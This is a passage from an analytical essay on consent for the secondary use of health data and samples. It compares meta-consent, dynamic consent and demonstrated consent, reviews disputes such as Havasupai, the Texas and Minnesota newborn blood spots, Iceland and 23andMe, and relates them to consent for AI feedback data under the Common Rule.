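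Choosing a default is harder for a platform that asks people about every study. Treating silence as refusal excludes everyone who ignores the emails from the research, but if silence counts as agreement, the system reverts to broad consent with a right to object.

### Meta-consent

Meta-consent is meant to reduce the number of requests by asking people beforehand which ones they want. The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed it, and their article *Meta consent* (2015) describes two steps. Health authorities first decide whether any research may go ahead without consent. People then choose dynamic consent, broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal for each type of research. Someone might give broad consent for universities to study her medical records, ask for a new request whenever a company wants her tissue, and refuse a third type outright. The platform applies her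 settings to each research application, and she can change them at any time.

*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, which describes a Danish trial of a smartphone app for meta-consent, gives four reasons for asking people's consent. It lets them approve or reject a project's purpose, protect themselves and their group from harm, control private information, and keep trusting their doctors. People presumably differ in how much each of these matters, which is a good argument for letting them choose how often researchers contact them.

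Bruns and Winkler (2024) object in *Dynamic consent* that meta-consent cannot include broad consent as an option if it is supposed to fix broad consent's defects. According to Wiertz and Boldt, Ploug and Holm answer that broad consent becomes acceptable when a person has chosen it over the alternatives, keeps receiving information and can switch. This addresses the complaint about control, since she has chosen to delegate. It does less to address the complaint about information, because when she chooses, she knows no more about future studies than any other donor.

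Meta-consent also needs categories, so it shares a problem with tiered consent. If the donor who supports cancer research but rejects cloning had set cancer research to "broad", she would get no request about a cancer study that used cloning. If she had asked to decide case by case, she would get that request, but also one for every other cancer study.

Cumyn, Barton and colleagues (2021) thought existing forms of consent were too slow and opaque for "learning" health systems, where research on patients' data is a continuing part of care. In *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, they discussed meta-consent with focus groups in Quebec as a possible fit for these systems.

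### The CHRIS study

CHRIS recruited 13,393 adults from a rural valley between 2011 and 2018 and follows their health over the long term. It has used dynamic consent from the start, partly because Italy's 2003 privacy code required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies. The researchers thought that going back to everyone each time would cost too much, but that ordinary broad consent was not enough for people who were providing genetic data, family histories and details of their drinking and drug use.

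The consent form has 13 items, eight of which are compulsory. Participants have to accept the tests, the processing and storage of their data and samples, the biobank, the drawing up of family trees, the research purpose and the lack of payment. They must also choose how to receive their medical reports. If someone refuses a required item, an assistant explains why the study needs it, and if they refuse again, they cannot take part. Participants can reverse their agreement to processing, storage and biobanking only by withdrawing from the study.

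They can change the other five at any time:

| Choice | First answer | Changes, 2011–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing coded data with research partners | 99.69% yes | 5 |
| Sharing coded data through research databases | 98.58% yes | 4 |
| Further contact from the study | 99.66% yes | 2 |
| Samples and data after death or incapacity | 86.45% further research, 8.67% anonymise, 4.88% destroy | 8 |
| Receiving individual results | not reported | 14 |

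Only 22 people, about one participant in 600, made these changes. The median time from first consent to change was 18 days, with a range of 1 to 2,069 days.

CHRIS participants agree to research on cardiovascular, neurological, metabolic and cancer-related health, with storage for 30 years, rather than approving each study. Mascalzoni and colleagues describe the consent as broad in its aims but very specific about access, sharing, oversight and what participants are told. This is close to the deep broad consent that Mikkelsen and colleagues later recommended, with a few changeable tiers added. Citing CHRIS to show that dynamic consent beats broad consent therefore mostly means comparing two forms of broad consent, one of which has more features.

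CHRIS asks participants again when it wants something substantially new. When Covid-19 interrupted its follow-up visits, the team used the platform to quickly contact more than 4,000 people about a separate Covid study with its own online consent. In 2018 the researchers began inviting people selected for particular genetic variants to further studies. Such an invitation can reveal something about a person's genes. The team asked participants for their views and then rewrote the question about individual results, which now covers four kinds of result, each with a disease as an example.

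Under dynamic consent, someone still has to decide whether a use is new enough to need fresh consent. Thompson and McNamee list how different the use must be, and who decides, among the unsettled questions about dynamic consent. An AI developer, for example, would have to decide whether training a more capable model on old comparisons is a new use or a continuation of the existing one.

### Contentment or inattention

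The 22 changes could mean that participants were content. Nearly all of them had initially agreed to share their data, and a 2014 survey of some of them found that they liked being able to change their minds. The staff spoke the local dialect, and local doctors supported the project. People also seem to have thought about the form when they filled it in. On the question about death or incapacity, which did not offer a simple yes, more than 13% chose to have their data anonymised or destroyed.

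They could equally have forgotten about it. Half of the changes came within 18 days, which looks more like people reconsidering the form than responding to anything the study did later. A right to change one's answers doesn't help people who have stopped thinking about them or who, like most of the Swedish donors in D'Abramo and colleagues' review, don't know the right exists.

Mackenzie's Mission gives some idea of what brings people back. Of the 4,081 portal users who had answered the optional questions, 272 (6.7%) later changed an answer. This is about 40 times the CHRIS rate, but these people had sought out the page, and they made 60.6% of their changes within an hour of their first answer. The later changes are more informative. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. When the project wrote to tell everyone that the portal would close in 92 days and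 their choices would become final, 43 people made 219 more. News of two large data breaches at Australian companies prompted at most one person to make changes.

People do reconsider their choices when something sends them back to the consent page, so a low rate of change partly reflects a lack of prompts. But the closing notice was about as strong a prompt as an email can be, and the people who acted on it amounted to only 1% of those who had made choices. This is some evidence that people were content with their choices, though they may simply not have read the email. Mascalzoni and colleagues don't report how many CHRIS participants opened their consent page and changed nothing, which would be the most useful figure. Haas and colleagues cite CHRIS as evidence that people's choices are stable, but Mascalzoni and colleagues are more careful about their own study and expect that changes may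 become more common as it shares more data.

Haas and colleagues also report that 82% of "the whole cohort" agreed to share data for health and medical research, compared with only 32% of those who had enquired about data. But the 82% covers only the 4,287 people who answered that optional question, a quarter of the participants. The 32% represents six of 19 people. These 19 belonged to couples in which at least one partner had contacted the project about data, so some of them may never have enquired themselves.

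Haas and colleagues think that these people were already wary and would have refused anyway. The answers they got may instead have put them off, but results from a different group of 132 participants make this less likely, at least as a general rule. That group went through the form with a member of staff. They said yes about as often as participants overall (69.3% of answers, against 65.8%) but were "Unsure" much less often. Help seems to have settled people's doubts without steering them toward yes or no.

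About 78% of respondents would let universities use their data, 59.2% would let governments, and 33.7% would let commercial organisations. 57.5% wanted to be told each time the project shared their data. If the three quarters who did not respond felt the same way, many of them had given broader permission than they would have if asked about each item separately.

### Fatigue, access and oversight

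The usual objection to dynamic consent is that people will tire of the requests and start clicking "accept" without reading. Wiertz and Boldt cite cookie notices and app terms as evidence that this fear is reasonable. Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that the objection rests on a misunderstanding, since CHRIS follows participants' preferences about how and how often to contact them. That reply is fair for CHRIS, but CHRIS avoids fatigue mainly by not asking about each study, so it can't show that a platform that did ask would avoid fatigue too.

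In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) studied the effort involved in a single decision by giving seven heart patients, aged 55 to 74, two prototype consent forms. One had a single screen, and the other had several, which let patients choose who could receive each kind of data. Ratings of workload and control didn't differ significantly, though a test with seven people could easily miss a real difference. In interviews, most preferred the longer form but wanted it to take less effort. They were happy with shortcuts for doctors and researchers but wanted finer control over insurers and policymakers, which is roughly what meta-consent would give them. One patient felt "powerless" about AI and wanted the form to disclose any use of it at the outset, and two others agreed.

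A second worry is that online consent excludes people who lack the equipment or skills. In South Tyrol, 79.2% of people used the internet in 2018, and older participants found the CHRIS platform harder to use. The CHRIS team kept paper materials, took changes by telephone, and used the visit to the centre to teach people how to find their page. It also replaced a 20-minute talk by an assistant with a film and about five minutes of conversation, and the assistants thought that understanding improved. These are good measures, but most require a staffed centre that participants can visit.

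People who consent at home also have less privacy than people who consent in a clinic. A partner or parent who wants a particular answer can sit beside them as they choose, or may know their password, and when the data is genetic, relatives have their own interest in the choice. Mascalzoni and colleagues don't discuss this problem. Their participants make their first choices at the study centre, which probably helps, but make later changes online or by telephone. Mackenzie's Mission required each partner to go through the material and consent individually, but an online form doesn't show who else is in the room.

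Some critics fear that individual control will weaken collective oversight, because participants' choices will compete with the authority of the bodies that govern research. Mascalzoni and colleagues answer that people in CHRIS choose only within limits already set by its governance, and the eight compulsory items support this. Their answer would be less convincing for a system that relied mainly on individual choices, since a committee might then approve a doubtful study because everyone in it had agreed.

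### Whether more choices bring more autonomy

Bruns and Winkler dispute the main argument for dynamic specific consent, that it respects people's autonomy better than broad consent does. In one version, broad consent fails because donors don't know enough. Bruns and Winkler reply that biobanks would then have to turn away people who want to give broad consent, and dynamic consent would become an obligation. They cite a survey of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent and study-by-study consent was the least popular model. A platform can also tell donors about every study without asking them to approve each one, and donors who dislike what they read can withdraw.

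The other version concerns control. Bruns and Winkler imagine Melvin, who allows study A to use his genetic data but refuses study B. He may have decided on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or been put off because a woman leads study B. Dynamic consent would enforce his choice in every case. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Bruns and Winkler hold that respecting autonomy means respecting reflective choices, and that nobody has a duty to restrict Melvin's data to studies led by men. They add that most choices on a real platform would be between studies that differ only in small details, and that withholding one sample is a poor way to direct more medical research toward women's health, because consent gives people authority only over their own affairs.

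The first argument is strong and gives a good reason to separate telling people about a use from asking their permission. The Melvin argument is weaker, because it would also discount refusals that researchers have to respect. If a man refuses to join a drug trial because he dislikes the doctor's name, the researchers still may not enrol him. Ethics boards don't inspect people's reasons for refusing, partly because those with good reasons shouldn't have to defend them to a stranger. Bruns and Winkler concede that O'Neill's criticism applies to informed consent generally, so it is an odd reason to prefer broad consent, which Melvin could also refuse on a whim.

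Wiertz and Boldt are less partisan and judge each model from five perspectives: self-determination, medical progress, democratic participation, justice, and the relationship between researchers and participants. Dynamic specific consent gives people much self-determination as long as they read the requests. From the standpoint of medical progress, it takes researchers less effort than paper forms, but somebody has to pay for the platform with money that could have gone to research. Upkeep should be cheaper, especially if one platform serves a whole country. Meta-consent has similar costs, although their size is in dispute, and it reduces fatigue by letting people choose broad consent where they are happy with it.

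On justice, Wiertz and Boldt note that a platform offering information in several languages and formats can still exclude people who struggle with the technology, though hospitals or doctors' offices could help them complete the form. They also warn that under any form of consent, if data protection is lax, people with resources and standing can choose their studies carefully while others accept whatever comes, including dubious research. Supporters of dynamic consent promise that continuing contact will reduce mistrust and teach people about research, but Wiertz and Boldt think this depends largely on how the platform works in practice. They would like the public to help draw up the categories for meta-consent, which they think would give it a clear advantage over dynamic specific consent.

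Wiertz and Boldt conclude that the right model depends on its surroundings, since none does best from all five perspectives. Consent can be less specific where data protection is strong, people trust the institutions, society is fairly equal, and anti-discrimination laws work. It also helps if researchers follow good practice and everyone agrees on which research is unethical. Platforms suit places where most people have the equipment and know how to use it, and meta-consent needs an open public debate about which kinds of research are controversial. Where much of this is missing, specific consent becomes more important. Wiertz and Boldt suggest that improving the surroundings may matter more than perfecting the form, and that attention can shift this way "without ethical loss".

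Most of this is convincing, but the last step goes too far. Better security and anti-discrimination laws reduce harm, but they don't protect people's interest in choosing which research to support, which Wiertz and Boldt themselves defend. Agreement about which research is unethical helps prevent uses that nearly everyone rejects, but it doesn't help a person whose objections are unusual. By Wiertz and Boldt's own test, human feedback seems to call for fairly specific consent, because people agree so little about which uses of AI are acceptable.

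Researchers may not welcome that conclusion. In Wiertz and Boldt's later interviews in Germany, *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns Surrounding the Implementation of New Forms of Consent for Health Data Research* (2024), researchers complained that collecting any kind of consent takes time and that they could do more without it. Some would have liked to work without consent, while others thought that patients' continued support depended on asking them.

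### Demonstrated consent

Barnes and colleagues propose keeping broad consent as the default and letting donors see what happens to their samples. They call this demonstrated consent. The system would mainly demonstrate how researchers use the sample, although the name suggests proof that a donor has understood.

The system relies on a blockchain, a shared record in which each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. When a donor gives a sample, the biobank creates a unique token for it on the blockchain and enters the donor's restrictions. When a laboratory applies to use the sample, a program compares the application with those restrictions and permits or blocks the transfer. Each use adds an entry. The donor never has to read these records directly, because a language model searches them and the study documents to answer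 the donor's questions in plain words. The model could also check what the donor has understood.

Parts of the idea already exist. *Dwarna* (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a blockchain platform for dynamic consent built at the University of Malta. Barnes and colleagues also cite a proof of concept in genomic research, in which using a language model for consent saved time without reducing participants' understanding. Demonstrated consent had no prototype when they published, although some of them were trying to build one, and their affiliations include a company called AminoChain. The language model is the attractive part for AI developers, because a company whose staff can't spend 15 minutes with each user could have a chatbot do it. The company would then be using its own product to explain its own terms, with an obvious interest in whether users consent.

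The journal published a set of commentaries on the proposal, and the one from Malta examines the technology most closely. Two of its authors had worked on Dwarna. In *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) ask why the record needs a blockchain. A blockchain is meant to let people verify it themselves, but Barnes and colleagues would have a private company run it and would put a language model between it and the donors. An ordinary database would work as well unless donors could also inspect the blockchain directly. A permanent record is also hard to reconcile with the European right to have personal data erased. Barnes and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that might help, but they don't specify how to apply them.

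The language model could also make mistakes. Barnes and colleagues expect that tying its answers to study documents will greatly reduce invented claims. Alexiou and colleagues reply that some risk will remain and that nobody has said how many errors would be acceptable. They also ask how the model would judge whether a donor has understood. Existing platforms often use a short quiz, which is crude but gives everyone the same questions.

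In *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance*, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025), including Holm, who helped devise meta-consent, find a related problem in the personal explanations. If the model words the request differently for each donor, each donor has agreed to a slightly different text, and it becomes hard to say exactly what any of them consented to. Showing everyone the same text, and using the chatbot only to answer questions about it, would remove much of this difficulty.

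Alexiou and colleagues also ask what would happen to a donor who never used the system. Barnes and colleagues say donors would never have to use it, so those who didn't would presumably stay under broad consent, like the three quarters of participants in Mackenzie's Mission who left the optional questions blank.

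## Cases where stored material was put to unforeseen uses

The people in the best-known disputes over stored samples had no platform for tracking how their material was used. Many learned of later uses only years later, and some sued. Their cases show what people object to in practice, and that courts have seldom said whether the original consent covered the later use.

### The Havasupai samples

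The Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, had an unusually high rate of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University got permission to take blood from members of the tribe to look for a genetic cause. The research eventually ruled one out, according to AZAPP Blog's *Havasupai Tribe v. Ariz. Board of Regents* (2008), a digest of Arizona appeals.

Members of the Havasupai Tribe understood that they were giving blood for diabetes research, but the consent form described much broader research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and shared it with other institutions. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2016) recounts that members discovered this years later and said they would not have agreed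 if they had been properly informed.

Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports that tribe members thought the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatised them. The migration research troubled them because it contradicted their religious account of the tribe's origins. Someone with no worries about privacy could still object to that.

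The tribe and individual members sued in 2004. Their claims included lack of informed consent, unapproved use of data and breach of medical confidentiality, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. In a 2008 brief for the individual members, *Tilousi v. Arizona Board of Regents*, lawyers also alleged that diabetes had been a "guise" for research on more than 100 people. One of the researchers denied wrongdoing.

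No court decided who was right. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims about informed consent and the rest of the case went back to the state courts. A state judge then dismissed it because the plaintiffs' letters announcing their claims did not meet a procedural rule. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), the Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case but ruled only on the letters. The university's governing board settled in 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 tribe members, returned the samples, and agreed to help the tribe build a clinic and a high school.

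The case ended in a settlement, which binds only the parties. It therefore did not establish that researchers must keep to the purpose they gave when they collected a sample, though people often cite it as if it had. Its influence has been on research ethics. Drabiak-Syed, for example, argues that researchers should count harm to a group, its culture and its dignity among the risks of a study, alongside the risks to each participant.

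### Newborn blood in Texas

American states test newborns for rare diseases using a few drops of blood from the heel, dried on a paper card. Until 2002, Texas threw the cards away after a short time. Then its health department began keeping them indefinitely for research without telling parents. The department reasoned that parents could already refuse the screening, and that it removed identifying details before sending any cards to researchers.

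The Texas Tribune's *DNA Deception* (2010), based on nine years of emails and internal documents, shows that some officials saw the problem. In 2003 one wrote that parents had "never consented for blood spots to be used for research", but added that the department probably already used some anonymous spots, so it might not matter much. In 2006 Texas A&M University, which had begun storing the cards, wanted to announce the arrangement, but officials asked it not to after one predicted that a press release would bring only bad publicity.

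Most of the research was medical, on subjects such as club foot, childhood cancer and exposure to lead before birth. But between 2003 and 2007, the department gave 800 anonymous samples to a US Armed Forces laboratory. The laboratory was building a database of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, to help identify missing people and solve old crimes.

Five parents sued the department in 2009 without knowing about the military laboratory. The department settled that December, before it had to hand over any documents, and agreed to destroy all samples taken before 27 May 2009. The Texas Tribune's *DSHS Will Destroy Blood Spots* (2009) quotes the department's explanation that settling allowed newborn screening to continue.

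The samples could probably have survived. The Texas Tribune's *DNA Destruction* (2010) describes a plan by privacy advocates and legislators to contact the families and ask for their consent electronically. The plaintiffs were willing to give up the settlement to allow this, but the department feared further lawsuits and didn't pursue the idea. Then the newspaper revealed the transfers to the military laboratory, the plaintiffs withdrew their offer, and the state incinerated more than 5 million samples.

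Destroying the samples was a loss to research. Akst's *Consent issues nix blood samples* quotes a Texas A&M scientist as saying that it put Texas "back to square one". The department couldn't destroy all of the samples because other organisations held at least 8,800 of them, as The Texas Tribune reported when parents brought a second lawsuit.

Texas later began asking parents first. The House Research Organization's *HB 411* describes a 2011 bill that required parents to opt in and barred the state health department from releasing material for forensic science or health insurance underwriting. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Use and Storage of Dried Blood Spots after NBS* sets out the current rules. The department may use the blood spot cards for its own testing and for some studies of disease, but must destroy them within two years unless a parent agrees to let it keep them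 for up to 25 years and allow outside researchers to use them.

### Minnesota and Michigan

Minnesota law required whoever took a child's blood for screening to tell the parents that the health department might keep the sample. Parents could refuse the test or have the sample destroyed afterwards. By the end of 2008 the department held more than 800,000 samples. The department and outside researchers had used more than 50,000 of them for something other than screening the child they came from. Some of this work was closely related to screening, such as developing new tests, and some had nothing to do with it.

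Nine families sued under a 2006 state genetic privacy law that required written informed consent to collect, use, store or share genetic information, unless another law expressly allowed it. The state argued that a dried drop of blood is not genetic information until somebody analyses it.

Two lower courts ruled for the state, but the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled for the families in *Bearder v. State of Minnesota* (2011). The majority reasoned that storing or sharing blood also means storing or sharing the DNA in it. The screening laws allowed the department to test babies and follow up on the results, but it needed written consent for other uses. *Genetic Privacy Law and the Bearder Case* (Cleveland, 2013) explains that three justices disagreed that blood samples were genetic information.

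The Havasupai never got a ruling like this one on the central question. The court left any remedy to a lower court, and the parties settled that part in January 2014. The state paid no damages but paid nearly $1 million towards the families' legal fees. It also began destroying about 1.1 million samples and test results. MPR News' *After settlement, Minn. to destroy 1.1M newborn blood samples* (2014) attributes the destruction to the settlement. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Lawsuit settlement allows newborn screening program to move forward* (2014) attributes it to the 2011 ruling and explains that the settlement only lifted an order to preserve the samples during the case.

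A 2012 law then let the department keep most samples for only 71 days unless parents agreed to longer storage. Legislators removed that limit two years later, with the support of a dozen medical organisations. MPR News' *State to resume indefinite storage of newborn health data* (2014) reports that indefinite storage began again that August, less than seven months after the destruction started. Parents can opt out. Olson (2014), in *Newborn Screening*, notes that research unrelated to screening still requires written consent and that the new law bans selling the samples.

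Four parents and their nine children in Michigan sued under the US Constitution over the state's storage of the children's blood samples. Michigan has asked parents for consent to research since May 2010, but it doesn't ask before storing the blood, which a nonprofit biobank intends to keep for 100 years. No researcher had used these children's samples. The parents won in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit ruled against them in *Kanuszewski v. Michigan Department of Health and Human Services* (2025).

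The appeal judges considered three possible rights. Parents have a right to direct their children's medical care, but storing a child's blood or using it for research isn't medical care of that child. The Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but the judges thought researchers learned nothing private about an individual child from anonymous samples. It also protects property against unreasonable seizure, but the parents had offered no argument that they owned the samples. The judges left open whether Michigan law might give the parents ownership.

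On the second point, the samples were anonymous only to the biobank and the researchers, because the health department kept the key that linked each code to a child. Data vendors commonly do something similar, giving the developer an annotator's worker number and keeping the name. A court that followed the Sixth Circuit's reasoning might well find that the developer had learned nothing private about the annotator, even if the ratings were revealing.

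The Minnesota families won because legislators had already passed a law requiring consent. The Michigan families had to argue that much older and more general rights required it, and that argument failed. Contributors who object to a new use of their feedback would probably face the same difficulty unless they could point to a statute or a contract.

Parents often object less to the research than to not being asked about it. Hui, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found in *The view of Hong Kong parents on secondary use of dried blood* that 76% of 1,012 parents knew their youngest child had been through newborn screening, but only 21% knew that the leftover blood could have other uses. A large proportion accepted medical research on it, even under a broad consent that couldn't specify every future study, but they mostly rejected an opt-out system. One parent in a discussion group compared a single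 consent for everything to a "buyout".

### Iceland's health records

In 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law that let the government license a private company to build a database of the whole nation's medical records. The licence went to deCODE genetics, which had lobbied for the law. Patients had given this information to their doctors to get treatment. Under the new law, their records would go into the database unless they filed an objection, an arrangement known as presumed consent. About 20,000 people, or 7% of the population, opted out.

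Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir wanted to keep her dead father's records out of Iceland's Health Sector Database. Officials refused, because the law didn't let people opt out on behalf of dead relatives. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour, holding that her own privacy was at stake because the records could reveal hereditary traits she might share.

The judges also found the law's safeguards too weak. The company would have encrypted people's identity numbers, but other details in the records could still have revealed who they were, and the law left much of the protection to regulators and the terms of the licence. The judges held that the constitution required parliament to set firmer limits itself. The company never built the database.

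This is the most awkward of these rulings for consent as usually understood. A consent form records one person's decision, but the complaint here came from the patient's daughter, and no choice by her father, however well informed, would have settled whether she minded. The judges also refused to accept a promise of later oversight in place of rules that people could read beforehand, which is a problem for any defence of broad consent that relies on governance.

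### 23andMe's customers

The genetic testing company 23andMe sold saliva tests for ancestry and health risks. It asked customers separately whether researchers could use their data, and about four in five agreed. The company also warned in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer personal information in a merger or bankruptcy.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it had about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won an auction for most of the business with a bid of $256 million. A nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders, then outbid Regeneron with $305 million. More than two dozen states sued to stop any sale of genetic data without each customer's express consent.

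A bankruptcy judge approved the sale to the nonprofit in June 2025, after the nonprofit had promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Unlike the Texas and Arizona settlements, the approval was a court decision, but it concerned one bankrupt company's sale on particular terms and didn't settle whether genetic data can generally be transferred without new consent.

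By June, 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, had asked 23andMe to delete their data. That was far more than the 1% or so who acted on the closing notice from Mackenzie's Mission, though the 23andMe customers had much more prompting, including heavy news coverage and public advice from state officials to do so. Even so, this is good evidence that low rates of change on consent platforms don't prove lasting contentment, because many people who had been happy to leave their data with one owner did not want to leave it with an unknown one.

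The customers had no say in the choice of buyer. A drug company and a nonprofit run by the founder might use the same data very differently, but the same clause in the privacy statement covered both.

### Old recordings and new models

A change in how AI models learn has recently given old brain recordings a new use, without anyone selling them or breaking an obvious promise. A traditional model for detecting epileptic seizures needs recordings in which an expert has marked each seizure, and marking them is slow and expensive. A foundation model, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, can learn from unmarked recordings. The developer hides a short stretch of a recording, the model predicts it from what comes before and after, and training corrects its errors. With repetition, the model learns the usual patterns of brain activity, and a developer can then adapt it to a particular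 task with a few marked examples.

Large, untidy archives are valuable for training brain foundation models. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* compares a typical seizure detector, trained on about 80 hours of recordings, with a foundation model called BrainWave, trained on more than 40,000 hours. Several leading models were trained on an archive from Temple University Hospital that holds recordings of more than 14,000 patients, dating from the early 2000s. Another was trained on brain scans from a long-running Alzheimer's study with over 1,700 participants.

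Some of the resulting uses are close to what patients might have expected, such as detecting early Alzheimer's disease, which BrainWave learned to do from only five examples. Companies also hope to use such models in headbands that measure stress or concentration at work, and some researchers use brain data to improve AI models that have nothing to do with medicine. A patient who had a brain recording for epilepsy 20 years ago could hardly have pictured the last two uses.

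So far the objections have come from scholars, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* gives no example of a patient who has complained. It describes possible problems, based largely on experience with other kinds of AI and medical data. It suggests that developers should think less about who owns brain data and more about stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to many collections of human genomic data. In March 2025 it announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* that a generative model trained on these data counts as a "data derivative" and therefore falls under the same agreement as the data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approved access,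 and they may not keep it when the project closes. They can ask to renew a project that is about to expire.

NIH's stated reason for the limits is that a model can memorise parts of its training data and later reveal them. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months later, describes the limits as a temporary pause until NIH can issue guidance. NIH asked for comments on how serious such leaks might be and how to prevent them, but not on whether the people who gave the data would accept this use. If researchers found a reliable way to stop leaks, the stated reason for the pause would disappear, and a participant who objected to commercial AI would be no better protected than before.

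NIH's method is more promising than its reason for using it. Its terms apply to the trained model, so a researcher can't escape them by deleting the data and keeping the model. A developer could do the same with human feedback by treating a reward model as a derivative of the comparisons it was trained on. That would be a severe restriction. NVIDIA could not have published such a model, and someone would have to decide whether the terms covered a second model trained on the first one's scores.

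NIH has also proposed changes to its wider data-sharing policy. Under the draft NIH (2025) published in December, researchers could share genomic data from samples collected after 2015 only if participants had opted in. Institutions would also have to consider controls on other data that people could see as harmful to a group, which is close to what Drabiak-Syed wanted after the Havasupai case. In its comments, AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, asked NIH to explicitly support AI development within controlled collections. The proposals were still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*.

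### Four kinds of failure

The cases involve four different failures, and some involve more than one.

| Case | What went wrong | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Havasupai | Use outside the purpose members understood; offence to the group's values | Settlement, 2010 |
| Texas | No consent | Settlement, 2009 |
| Minnesota | No written consent | Ruling for the families, 2011; settlement on remedies, 2014 |
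| Michigan | No consent to storage | Ruling for the state, 2025 |
| Iceland | No consent beyond silence; transfer to a private company | Ruling for the daughter, 2003 |
| 23andMe | Change of owner | Court-approved sale, 2025 |

Where there was no consent, asking for it would have prevented much of the trouble. The Texas plaintiffs were willing to let the state keep the samples if it asked families first, and the Hong Kong survey suggests that many parents would say yes. But asking would not have been enough to prevent the transfer to the military laboratory. If parents had agreed to "public health research", someone would still have had to notice that a forensic database didn't qualify. The officials who approved the transfer thought it was for a good cause, so somebody outside the department needed to check.

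When researchers use material outside its stated purpose, a clearer consent form would have helped only if they already had the new purpose in mind when they collected the material. If the Havasupai's lawyers were right that diabetes was a pretext, an honest form would have let members refuse. If the other studies were a later idea, the researchers could not have listed them on the form, but they could have gone back and asked. Asking a hundred or so people in one community would have been much easier than asking thousands of annotators around the world.

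Broader wording in a consent form can make things worse. The form's reference to behavioural and medical disorders easily covered schizophrenia, so the university could argue that members had agreed to that research. The wording didn't make the research less offensive to them, and it shifted the dispute from whether the researchers had exceeded their permission to whether that permission should have counted.

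Other uses fall within the terms and still offend a group. Individual consent is badly suited to these because the research also affects people who never signed anything. A study of the tribe's origins could upset members who gave no blood just as much as those who did. The only real protection is a review before the study begins by someone who knows the group's values, preferably someone the group has chosen. The same may be true of feedback. If a developer uses a few hundred people's ratings to set how a model talks about their religion, the others who share it have a stake in the result.

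23andMe had told its customers that their data might be transferred to a new owner, but disclosure alone was not enough to protect them. A stronger clause could have required the company to delete each customer's data unless the customer accepted the new owner. Companies have little reason to offer such a clause, since the data may be the main thing a buyer wants. Without one, customers depended on state officials to object and on a judge to approve the terms.

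Foundation models are hard to place in any of these groups. The same model could be adapted to detect Alzheimer's or to run a headband that checks whether employees are concentrating. A patient's consent to "future research on health and disease" covers the first use but hardly the second. A committee that reviews the training can't know which uses will follow, so someone has to check again each time a developer adapts the model. NIH's limits on sharing make that possible because only people who have to ask permission hold the model. These checks end once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

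## What American and European rules require of open-ended consent

For people who give feedback to AI developers, the closest thing in the United States to a consent law like Minnesota's is the Common Rule, which governs research on people that the federal government conducts or supports. In Europe it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data and applies to companies tuning chatbots as well as universities running surveys. Both have provisions for consent to research that can't yet be described. Both also let organisations use data without consent in some circumstances, and this can be easier for an organisation that has never asked for consent than for one that has.

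### What an American form must say

Before the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, American researchers who wanted to reuse identifiable records or samples had to ask people to consent to the particular study or ask an ethics board to waive consent. The revision also lets researchers ask for broad consent to later studies when they ask for consent to the first one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

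The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) allows the new option, broad consent, only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and biospecimens, not for collecting them. A university laboratory that asks people to compare chatbot answers would need ordinary consent for the session, and could then ask for broad consent to keep the comparisons for other research.

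Section 46.116(d) of the rule lists what the form must contain. The form must explain the foreseeable risks and benefits, how far researchers will keep the records confidential, and that people can refuse or stop without penalty. It must describe the information or samples that researchers might use, whether they might share them, and what types of institution might do the research. It must say how long researchers may store and use the material, which can be indefinitely, and give a contact for questions or complaints of harm. It must also say that people may not receive results that matter for their health, unless the researchers know that they will always pass these on. Where relevant, the form must mention commercial profit and whole-genome sequencing.

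The description of future research can be general, but it has to be informative enough that a reasonable person would expect the kinds of research that follow. Someone who agreed to let their feedback be used for "research on improving language models" would probably expect another laboratory to train a reward model on their comparisons. It is much less clear that they would expect a study of whether they were stressed while making those comparisons.

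If people won't be told about each study, the consent form must say so and add that they might have refused some of the studies if asked. An ethics board cannot leave out or alter this statement or any other required element. The statement accurately describes the weakness of broad consent on the value criterion. It may not put many people off, since a warning about moral concerns made an open-ended policy more acceptable in the survey by De Vries and colleagues.

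### The two exemptions

Broad consent appeals to researchers because it can qualify their work for two exemptions from the Common Rule's ordinary review. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), one exemption covers storing identifiable material for possible later research, and the other covers the later research itself. Both require a "limited" review by an ethics board.

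Suppose the university laboratory wants to keep its comparisons, with names attached, for other scientists. For the storage exemption, the board checks that the laboratory properly obtained and documented broad consent. If the laboratory changes how it stores the data for research purposes, the board also checks how privacy is protected. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) does not require the board to make the other findings needed for ordinary approval, such as whether the risks are reasonable in view of the benefits.

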